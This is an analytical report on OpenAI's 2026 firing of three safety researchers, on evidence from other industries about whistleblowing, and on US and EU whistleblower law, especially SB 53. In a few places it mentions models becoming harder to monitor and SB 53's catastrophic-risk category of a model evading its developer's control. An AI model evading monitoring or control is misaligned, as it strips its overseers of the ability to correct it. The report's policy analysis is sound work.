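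On October 8 the researchers published a four-page letter to the company's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of The Information's article. They argued that they had no motive to leak, because the article undermined their effort to get companies to agree on limits on unmonitorable designs. They said they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time".

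They also wrote that Wang's inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, that she could not remove the access herself, and that the IT department had not acted on her request. The letter mentions a rumor that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond.

OpenAI answered the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

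Both accounts leave gaps. The researchers could be telling the truth about The Information and still have told Greenblatt something that OpenAI considered secret. Balesni's statement that he removed sensitive details implies that he shared other material, so the dispute may be about who decides what is sensitive. Aschenbrenner's case involved the same question. OpenAI has made one general charge against three people who may have done different things, such as opening an executive's email by mistake and discussing model designs on Signal.

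Even the subject of the information is unclear. Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which would normally mean the company's computing systems. Later reports instead described model designs, which would normally mean how a model works. No outside body has publicly reviewed either account.

### Why OpenAI guards its designs

An AI lab has good reason to stop employees from deciding which secrets to share. An engineer can explain a valuable design in a few sentences, without copying the very large files that stealing a model requires. A rival that hears the explanation could avoid months of failed experiments, and the lab might never find out who talked.

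Spies and thieves have already targeted AI companies. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the company's designs from employees' discussions. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets.

On October 9, 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The arrest supports the company's general argument that insiders can be a threat, but it does not help explain the three dismissals because it came eight days after them. Free Press Journal gives an earlier date for the arrest.

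Secrecy can also help safety, because rivals who learn that a less readable design performs better may copy it. The three researchers seem to accept part of this argument, since they complained that The Information's article had set back their own work. Aschenbrenner had urged OpenAI in his memo to protect its secrets better, so he and the company disagreed more about who could be trusted with information than about the danger of espionage.

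OpenAI also has a reason not to publish its evidence, because describing the information in detail could spread it further. But the company could still show the evidence to an independent investigator who agrees to keep it secret.

### Contact with outside evaluators

Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. Less than three weeks before the dismissals, Altman had called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea". The criticism is only partly fair, because a formal agreement, unlike a private chat on Signal, lets a company choose what evaluators may see and bind them to secrecy.

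Koch and his co-authors make a stronger case about what the researchers were trying to protect. They point out that OpenAI's own paper on GPT-6 Astra described the model as harder to monitor. Outsiders had good reason to ask about that, and Korbak had worked on what made it harder to monitor.

Unclear rules are especially risky for staff whose job is to talk to outsiders. Suppose each conversation carries an independent 1% chance that a manager will later call it a breach. The chance of at least one accusation is about 5% for an employee who has five conversations and about 40% for one who has 50. The safest response is to talk less, even when what they know would help an evaluator find a fault.

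The researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Requiring written approval for every conversation would be clear, but it might reduce useful contact even more than a vague rule. A better policy would list the subjects staff can discuss freely and name someone who can quickly approve the rest.

They also feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI has not done so; in November it announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR. In the internal memo, OpenAI agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which also included keeping its models monitorable. This is a level 2 outcome because OpenAI expressed agreement but is not known to have published new rules for such conversations.

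### The letter from House Democrats

Within days of the dismissals, Representative Greg Casar wrote on X that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". On October 29 he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman to express concern about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of November 13.

The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

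Those questions cover most of the important gaps in the public record. But calling the three "apparent whistleblowers" assumes part of the answer. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who doubted that any law protects disclosures to private safety groups and withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had treated the three fairly.

No reply from OpenAI had become public by early December, though it may have answered privately. The signatories could not force it to answer because their party, the House minority, could not issue a subpoena on its own.

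### How to tell retaliation from discipline

When an employee criticizes a company and is later fired for breaking a rule, outsiders can find it hard to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. All three researchers had posted on X in September about safety or the need to slow AI development, according to a CNBC report that Bot Mutiny cites. But the researchers mention in their own letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the company is not known to have fired anyone for signing. Public support for slower development was evidently not enough to get someone fired. It was also fairly safe, since OpenAI had endorsed the statement, while pressing managers about the design of a flagship model could be much riskier for an employee.

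The three researchers' jobs make their case harder to judge. Staff who investigate a model's dangers are likely to be among its strongest critics, and they also deal most with outside experts. An honest search for a leak would therefore often lead to vocal safety researchers. A manager could also use such a search as a pretext for firing a critic, because almost anyone who talks to outsiders every day will eventually break some rule.

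A company can have both motives at once. The useful test is whether OpenAI would have fired, for the same conduct, an employee who had not spoken out. Several kinds of records could help answer that.

| Record | Finding that would support OpenAI | Finding that would support the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules in force at the time | They clearly banned the contacts | They were vague, or OpenAI issued them afterwards |
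| Messages to METR and Greenblatt | They contained design details that nobody had approved for sharing | They contained only approved or harmless information |
| Managers' instructions to Korbak and Balesni | Managers had told them to stop | Managers knew of the contacts and encouraged them |
| Email logs and IT requests | Wang opened several messages or reported late | She opened one message by mistake and had already asked IT to remove the access |
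| Executives' messages about the firings | They discuss only the breaches | They discuss the researchers' criticism |
| Earlier disciplinary cases | OpenAI had fired others for similar breaches | OpenAI had only warned others |

The earlier cases would probably be the most useful evidence, because a company can carefully explain one dismissal but can't easily change how it treated other people years earlier. The messages to Greenblatt may no longer exist. OpenAI holds most of the other records, and a lawsuit or an official investigation could force it to hand them over.

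### Whether the firings silenced others

The most direct evidence of a chilling effect comes from the three researchers. Korbak and colleagues wrote that communications about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang warned that anyone still at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The three can report only secondhand how current employees feel. They also have an interest in making the company's decision look harmful, although that doesn't make their account wrong.

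Earlier, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there had been a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on publishing research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. His account deserves some weight because he had recently worked there, but he was describing limits on what researchers could publish, not a fear of dismissal.

Some employees have shown caution by signing open letters anonymously. But the right-to-warn letter and *Pacing the Frontier* both came before the October firings, so they are not evidence of the firings' effect.

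There is also evidence that dismissals do not silence everyone. Less than two months after OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, four of its current employees anonymously signed the right-to-warn letter. Two others warned executives about security before the Hugging Face break-in. Somebody also told the Wall Street Journal about the October firings, and the three researchers say it wasn't them. That person may have been an undeterred employee or someone who wanted to make the company's case.

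The October firings probably discouraged some staff from speaking up, since they saw colleagues lose their jobs without a clear public explanation. But nobody has shown that fewer employees raised concerns afterwards. An anonymous survey of safety staff, repeated over time, would be better evidence. OpenAI could also publish how many reports its internal hotline received before and after October, though a drop could have more than one explanation. METR and other evaluators might notice a change sooner, if employees who used to explain test results over the phone began to refer every question to a lawyer.

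## What studies of other industries show about whistleblowers and the press

Too few AI employees have spoken out, and too recently, for anyone to measure what usually happens to them or how often a company behaves better afterwards. Economists have studied both questions in other industries, using hundreds of cases, fines and lawsuits. Most of this work concerns financial fraud, so its results apply only partly to AI labs.

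### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 lawsuits by groups of shareholders and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed weak cases, such as those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to work out who had first revealed it.

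The company itself revealed the problem in roughly 30% of the cases, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the remaining 152 cases, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the SEC only 7%. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%. Journalists apparently concentrate on big scandals, which help their careers.

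In calculating these shares, the economists credited the media with discovering a fraud only if the story did not attribute its information to a source, even an anonymous one. Under that rule, the Financial Times report on OpenAI's shortened testing would be credited to the people who talked to the newspaper. Employees may also have secretly tipped off reporters or investors who then got the credit, so the 17% credited to employees is probably too low.

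Of the employees who spoke out and whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. The study's percentages imply that this was 14 of 17 people, so the exact rate is uncertain. Many also reported moving to another industry, and often another town, to escape harassment. A lawyer for one whistleblower at Xerox said his client would "never get a job in Corporate America again".

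Like Beri and Baker's sample, this one leaves out employees who kept quiet, perhaps because speaking up would have cost them even more.

Legal protection for whistleblowers had no visible effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, strengthened employees' protection against dismissal for reporting fraud. The share of detected frauds that employees exposed then fell from 18% to 13%. This is a weak test because auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, so employees could have exposed as many frauds as before and still accounted for a smaller share.

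### Whether money brings people forward

Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals that a company has defrauded the US government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards matter most in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in their sample, compared with 14% of the frauds in other industries. Three employees whose suits had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

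Healthcare workers might speak up more for other reasons, such as concern for patients or easier access to executives. But the gap remained when the economists accounted for whether an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. Healthcare also didn't have a higher share of frivolous lawsuits. The main weakness is again the small sample. The percentages imply that employees exposed only about nine of 22 healthcare frauds, so a few different cases could have changed the result considerably.

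An experiment can avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who is offered a reward. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) put 471 participants into simulated companies, each with a manager and two employees, while others played members of the public. A manager could break the law to increase the company's earnings, which benefited the employees but took money from the public. Each employee had to say in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions, the employee received a $5 reward for reporting.

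The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the manager's conduct cost them money, and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

| Public knew of its losses | Public could judge the whistleblower | Willing to report without a reward | Willing to report with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
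| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

Rewards greatly increased reporting in three of the four settings. Public judgment discouraged reporting when the public did not know about the harm, probably because employees expected people to see them as disloyal. When the public knew, judgment encouraged reporting, but only if there was also a reward. These differences are rough, since each combination had only about 26 employees. Participants also risked only a few dollars, not their careers.

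A larger experiment in a real workplace found that rewards can reduce reporting. Fiorin (2022), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked 2,040 employees of Afghanistan's education ministry to report colleagues who had missed work. When employees knew the ministry might punish those colleagues, 15% reported someone without a reward, but 10% did when offered one. When they knew the reports would stay with the researchers, the reward raised reporting from 6% to 12%. Many employees apparently felt it was wrong to take money for harming a colleague. In a later survey, 42% thought unpaid reporting was wrong, and 69% objected to paid reporting.

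The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. The Afghan employees were informing on people they worked with every day, while the American participants knew their manager only through a few computer tasks. The Afghan rewards were worth only a few hours' pay. A payment of millions might overcome the same reluctance, because it could make up for a ruined career. The Afghan employees also worried about retaliation. About 75% thought they might face problems for reporting, and those who expected problems were less likely to report.

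Outside rewards might also lead employees to skip their company's own reporting channels, a risk that *Environmental governance and whistleblower rewards* calls the "discouragement effect". Some companies lobbied against the SEC's reward program when it was introduced, but they had weaker internal compliance systems than companies that did not lobby, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). Their opposition is therefore weak evidence that rewards undermine channels that work well.

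### Whether companies behave better afterwards

Researchers estimate the effect of an accusation by comparing the change at accused companies with the change at similar companies that nobody accused. Suppose serious accounting errors fall from 20 to 12 per 100 companies in the accused group and from 20 to 17 in the other group. Errors in the accused group would probably have fallen by three anyway, so the accusations may explain the other five.

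The comparison supports a causal claim only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the accusations. Nobody can observe that directly, but it is more believable if the groups had followed similar trends for years beforehand.

Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, found that companies that faced whistleblower allegations were less likely to misreport their finances and less aggressive in avoiding tax for at least two years after the year of the allegation. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct*, the study covered 317 public companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2003 and 2010.

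In Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, Wilde's explanation is that managers realize after a complaint that the SEC or another regulator may look at them more closely. But employees may be most likely to complain when a company's conduct is unusually bad, and such conduct might have improved somewhat anyway. The study also leaves out whistleblowers who never filed a retaliation claim, including any whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem.

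Investors punish some companies too. In *Whistle blowing target firm characteristics and economic consequences*, Bowen, Call and Rajgopal found that share prices fell by an average of 2.8%, compared with the market, in the five days around a public allegation, and by 7.3% when the allegation was that a company had manipulated its earnings. In *The deterrence effect of whistleblowing*, Johannesen and Stolper (2017) found that Swiss banks with known ties to tax evasion lost 2.2% of their market value in four days after a leak of customer files from a bank in Liechtenstein in 2008, while banks with no such ties lost nothing. Later leaks had smaller effects.

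### What internal reports reveal

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used data from more than 900 public companies to test whether a rise in internal complaints is bad news, as companies often assume. They summarize the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting hotlines, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

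Companies whose employees used whistleblower hotlines more had fewer legal problems later. An increase of one standard deviation in use, a typical difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the next three years. Reports to outside regulators did not increase.

The result does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because a company with honest managers may both encourage complaints and break fewer laws. Companies with weaker governance did use their systems less. But if complaints mainly reflected misconduct, we would expect companies with the busiest hotlines to face more lawsuits, and the study found that they faced fewer. A hotline's effect may depend largely on what managers do with complaints. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) raises the possibility that a hotline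 does harm if nobody punishes the misconduct it reveals.

### What happens when a local newspaper closes

The strongest evidence about the press comes from places where a local newspaper closed. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that after a closure, violations at local facilities of public companies rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The larger rise in penalties suggests that the violations became more serious.

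The study covered 33 newspaper closures, which affected 1,357 facilities such as factories, stores and mines. It compared each facility's record of violations in the three years before and after a closure with the records of facilities elsewhere in the same state. The violations ranged from unsafe workplaces and pollution to fraud.

A local recession could have killed a newspaper and also led factories to cut corners. Heese and colleagues checked for this in several ways:

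- Facilities in the two groups had similar trends before the closures.
- When the researchers assigned 1,000 sets of random dates to the closures, the effect almost disappeared.
- The effect was concentrated in places with few newspapers and at facilities owned by large or heavily covered companies, although a recession would have hit other facilities too.
- Closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers, also led to more violations. Craigslist had no obvious reason to affect how a factory behaved.

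Together these checks make a causal effect likely. Its size is less certain, because the average facility had only about one violation every six years, and percentage changes are hard to estimate when most years have none. The study also counts only violations that regulators detected. If newspapers help regulators find violations, some would have gone undetected after a newspaper closed, and the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

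Journalists interviewed for *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On* said that national newspapers, financial analysts and rating agencies can partly replace a lost local paper. That fits the finding that losing a paper had a weaker effect in places that still had others.

### Which findings apply to AI labs

The frauds in these studies broke a known law and usually caused a loss that a court could measure. An AI safety warning may concern something legal that has not yet hurt anyone. Dyck and colleagues would have missed such a warning because they included only cases in which shareholders had sued. We therefore can't use their percentages to estimate how many dangerous decisions at AI labs come to light through employees.

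Their explanation for why employees matter does apply to AI labs. Employees learn about problems through their normal work, while investors and regulators have to search for them. This advantage is probably greater at an AI lab than at most companies, because a public company must at least publish audited accounts, and no comparable audit covers a lab's unreleased models.

Rewards are harder to transfer to AI. The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, and there is nothing to recover if a dangerous model has not yet caused harm. A share of penalties might not be enough either. If the court counted violations narrowly and California won only $200,000 from OpenAI, a 30% share would be $60,000, far less than the $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. A reward would need a different basis, such as a fixed sum, to be worth the risk for someone in his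 position.

False reports could also be a bigger problem at AI labs than in healthcare. In healthcare, a court can dismiss a claim if the company's bills turn out to be accurate. But if an employee warns that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and nothing happens, the warning may still have been right. Someone would have to judge the quality of the evidence, which takes technical skill and access to the lab's tests.

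The newspaper study offers better evidence about legal but harmful conduct. Factories may legally release some toxic chemicals, and Heese and colleagues found that these releases rose by about 18% after a newspaper closed. Press coverage seems to restrain companies even where they might not be breaking a law. Workers' complaints may also help. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* concludes that workplaces become less safe when workers are deterred from complaining. But injuries and chemical releases can be counted, whereas there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an unreleased model is.

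Local newspapers are also a poor comparison for the reporters who cover AI. National and international outlets cover the large labs, so losing any one newspaper would probably matter less than it does in a small county. Losing the few reporters who have sources inside a lab and understand its technical work would be a closer equivalent.

AI labs differ most from the companies in these studies in their employees' equity. Dyck and colleagues tested whether employees with stock options behaved more like investors, who have a financial interest in catching fraud. They found no difference, but they classed a company's holdings as high if the average was above $6,699 per employee. Kokotajlo's stake was about 250 times that amount, so the result is almost no evidence about people like him.

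In theory, a large equity stake could encourage or discourage reporting. An employee might report a fraud early to save the company from a worse scandal, but might keep quiet about a problem that would delay a profitable model, because the delay would usually cost shareholders money. Butler and colleagues describe an experiment in which sharing profits encouraged workers to report colleagues who shirked. Equity might likewise make lab staff quicker to report a careless coworker than a careless chief executive. At a private lab that controls when staff can sell their shares, equity probably discourages criticism of the company.

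Lab employees can find new work more easily. Many of the fraud whistleblowers had to leave their industry, whereas Jan Leike quickly moved to a rival lab. Losing a job should therefore deter an AI researcher less than it deterred a Xerox executive. But Leike criticized his employer's priorities without releasing secret documents. Other labs have their own secrets to protect, so they may be less willing to hire someone who has leaked an employer's documents.

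The risk of retaliation probably applies to AI labs too, because managers have similar reasons to punish critics in any industry. The dismissals at OpenAI may be examples, but they are too few and too contested to estimate how often AI labs retaliate.

In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, exposure to public judgment discouraged people from reporting problems that the public couldn't see. The public usually can't see a flaw in an unreleased AI model, so confidential channels may bring in more warnings than channels that reveal the whistleblower's name. A lab should not treat a rise in such warnings as evidence that its models have become more dangerous, since Stubben and Welch found fewer lawsuits at companies whose staff reported more.

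Wilde's result is the least certain to apply to AI labs. He argues that companies improved because a complaint made an investigation by the SEC or another regulator more likely. An AI lab that misleads investors may also fear an investigation, but no federal agency has a general duty to investigate a warning that a lawful model is unsafe. Lab managers have more reason to worry about state attorneys general, at least since California sued OpenAI.

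## What current law and company policies protect

Whether a lab employee can safely report a danger depends on who the employee is, what they report and who receives the report. No single federal law protects whistleblowers at every private company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Lab employees rely instead on several narrower laws.

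| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Suspected violations of law | Government bodies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies |
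| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Staff of publicly traded companies | Suspected securities violations and fraud on shareholders | Supervisors, federal agencies, members of Congress |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks; breaches of the law's transparency rules | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
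| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of listed areas of EU law | Employers, authorities and, in some cases, the public |

### Why a lawful danger is hard to report

California's general whistleblower statute matters most, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law, so an honest mistake doesn't remove the protection. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the statute doesn't protect contractors, whom labs often hire to attack models in search of flaws, or employees who report dangers that break no law.

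The second gap concerns the hypothetical lab that releases a model with weak safeguards against cyberattacks and misrepresents its test results. Because the lab's conduct might be legal, Bullock and Arnold doubt that an employee fired after taking those results to a government agency would have any claim.

New York's law closes both gaps, because it covers contractors and a danger of significant harm to even one person can be enough for protection. Employees must generally try to tell their employer before they go to a public body, unless the danger is imminent and serious. The San Francisco Public Press reported that New York's frontier AI law, enacted in December 2025, relies on this existing statute to protect whistleblowers. The statute does little for the many lab employees who work in California.

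Federal law protects government employees who report substantial and specific dangers, but it gives private-sector workers similar protection only in certain industries. Railroad workers who report hazardous safety conditions, for example, have clearer protection than AI lab employees who warn that a model is unsafe.

Federal securities law protects some lab employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of publicly traded companies, which include Google and Meta, and would cover Anthropic's staff once the company sells shares to the public. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also protects people at private companies if they report to the SEC, and it created the agency's whistleblower reward program. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold. But both laws concern securities violations, so a warning about a dangerous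 model qualifies only if the employee reasonably believes that the company also deceived its investors or broke an SEC rule.

Another federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, shields people who give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. It does not cover disclosures to newspapers.

### What SB 53 added

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills the gap in protection for employees who report dangers that break no law. Under the text on the legal website FindLaw, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for disclosing a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The law's definitions of those terms, also on FindLaw, make the protection much narrower than this wording suggests.

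A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harmful theft of a model's weights and a loss of control that injures someone. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, since they protect the weights, while a narrow reading might include only part of the safety team. A court may have to decide which reading applies.

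A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
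- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under these conditions, a model certain to injure 40 people would fall below the threshold, while one with a small but material chance of killing 60 could meet it. The hypothetical lab's model would probably not qualify, because its users would be directing the cyberattacks.

SB 53 may be most useful because it turned several voluntary promises into legal duties, which means section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports a breach. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An engineer with no safety role would therefore be protected for telling the attorney general that the company had skipped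 a test its framework required. When OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week in 2024, its safety policy was only a voluntary commitment.

SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted xAI and OpenAI as the only developers publicly known to meet the computing threshold, and OpenAI as the only one that also met the revenue threshold. The list is almost certainly longer now.

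Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. But the law doesn't forbid a company from trying to identify the person, which may be easy if only a few employees can use the channel. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee who sincerely reports a danger on thin evidence and is then identified might have no claim under SB 53.

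The law does not expressly protect disclosure to the press or the public, even when the danger is imminent. Its ban on restrictive contracts likewise covers only those that block protected disclosures, such as disclosures to managers or the authorities. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by two whistleblower lawyers, describes the ban more broadly than the text supports, as covering agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly.

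An employee who follows the rules may still achieve little. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a dangerous model is legal, and no federal agency has established authority over such risks.

### What a dismissed employee could win

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees most when the company had both retaliatory and legitimate motives.

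A judge can also issue an early order against the company and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. Employees who win can recover their lawyers' fees.

Lawyers disagree about whether they can also recover lost pay and other damages:

- Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, tells companies that employees may seek damages for any harm they suffer.
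- The lawyers in Bloomberg Government object that SB 53 does not explicitly authorize compensation for economic harm or emotional distress.
- Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts litigation over the question.

The critics are right that the text of SB 53 mentions fees and injunctions but not damages. However, the law also preserves remedies under other state laws. A dismissed employee could add a claim for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, as Gantt, a Harvard law student, suggests. California courts already award damages for such claims, so an employee with a strong case would probably get some money, but perhaps only after a long dispute about the legal basis.

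The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large developer. SB 53's better-known penalty of up to $1 million applies to breaches of its transparency rules.

### The late amendments and the case for a narrow law

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the bill passed, amendments limited protection to covered employees and narrowed what they could report, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The governor's expert panel had suggested that covering contractors and other third parties would make companies more accountable. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the newspaper he could not recall the details of the changes.

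An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, while the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. The public record does not show who proposed the new whistleblower language.

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that had supported an early draft, complained that whistleblowers would now need "a crystal ball" to show that a danger would cause enough damage. The threshold is hard to judge, but her objection goes a little too far, since the law requires only reasonable cause to believe that it would, not proof. The San Francisco Public Press also claims that SB 53 protects people only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. But such predictions are most of what the catastrophic-risk provision covers, and employees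 can also report a breach of the safety framework before anyone gets hurt.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He argued that if too many people qualify, more of them will use the protection unfairly, and that labs have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to restrict who may receive a report, but a weaker reason to restrict who may make one, because a contractor who writes to the attorney general is not giving a secret to a rival.

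A better argument for protecting only safety staff is that they can judge these risks well and would send the state fewer mistaken warnings. The SEC's backlog of tips shows that the number of reports can be a problem. But SB 53 leaves out contractors who test models, and they may understand a particular danger better than many employees do.

The law is a level 5 outcome because it imposes binding duties. Insiders deserve some credit for it. Bullock and Arnold write that the dispute over OpenAI's exit papers helped convince lawmakers that AI staff needed more protection. But Wiener had introduced an earlier AI safety bill three months before that dispute began, so California might well have passed a similar law anyway.

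No retaliation suit under SB 53 is publicly known. The first official figures should come after January 1, 2027, when the attorney general must begin publishing an annual, anonymized summary of covered employees' reports. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in does cite SB 53, but to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

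### Staff in Europe

Lab employees in the European Union have broader rights. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which each member country writes into its own law, also protects contractors, former workers and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The directive can protect disclosures to the media too, as OpenAI acknowledges in its EU policy.

The directive still requires a suspected breach of EU law, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the directive has covered reports of breaches of the Act. An employee in Dublin who thinks a lab has ignored such a risk can therefore report a breach of law, while a colleague in San Francisco may have to show that the danger meets SB 53's threshold.

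Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, outside the EU. British law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, with no 50-person threshold.

### How the laws apply to the three dismissed researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026 shows why it matters who receives a disclosure. All three worked on safety and would probably count as covered employees under SB 53.

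OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information. The company called it a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press, and other reports said the information had gone to an outside safety group. If so, none of the main whistleblower laws would protect the sharing, even if the information revealed a grave danger. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 cover reports to public authorities and to people inside the company, not to a private research group. European law probably wouldn't help either, since a private message to a researcher is not a disclosure to the public. Wang's opening of an executive's email was not a report of any kind.

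The researchers deny breaking the rules. They told NPR that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. Even if they are right, the dismissals were not necessarily illegal, because at-will employment allows a company to dismiss someone for a mistaken or unfair reason. Each researcher would need to identify a protected report that contributed to the decision.

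The letter by Korbak and colleagues describes no report to a government body, so a claim would have to rest on what they told people inside OpenAI. Balesni says he was talking with board members and top executives about his work on keeping models monitorable. If he had warned his manager that a less readable model might evade OpenAI's control and cause a mass-casualty attack, SB 53 could protect that warning, provided he had reasonable cause to believe it. Once he showed that the warning had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for his outside contacts.

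A general remark that monitorability was getting worse probably wouldn't be enough. One of the employees might have a stronger claim if they had told managers that OpenAI was breaking its published safety framework, because section 1102.5 would then apply and they would not have to show a catastrophic risk. Wang's prompt report of her email mistake was about her own conduct, so she would need to point to some other warning.

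The three researchers would therefore probably lose if OpenAI's account is accurate. If their own account is accurate, they might win, but only with evidence of internal warnings that has not become public.

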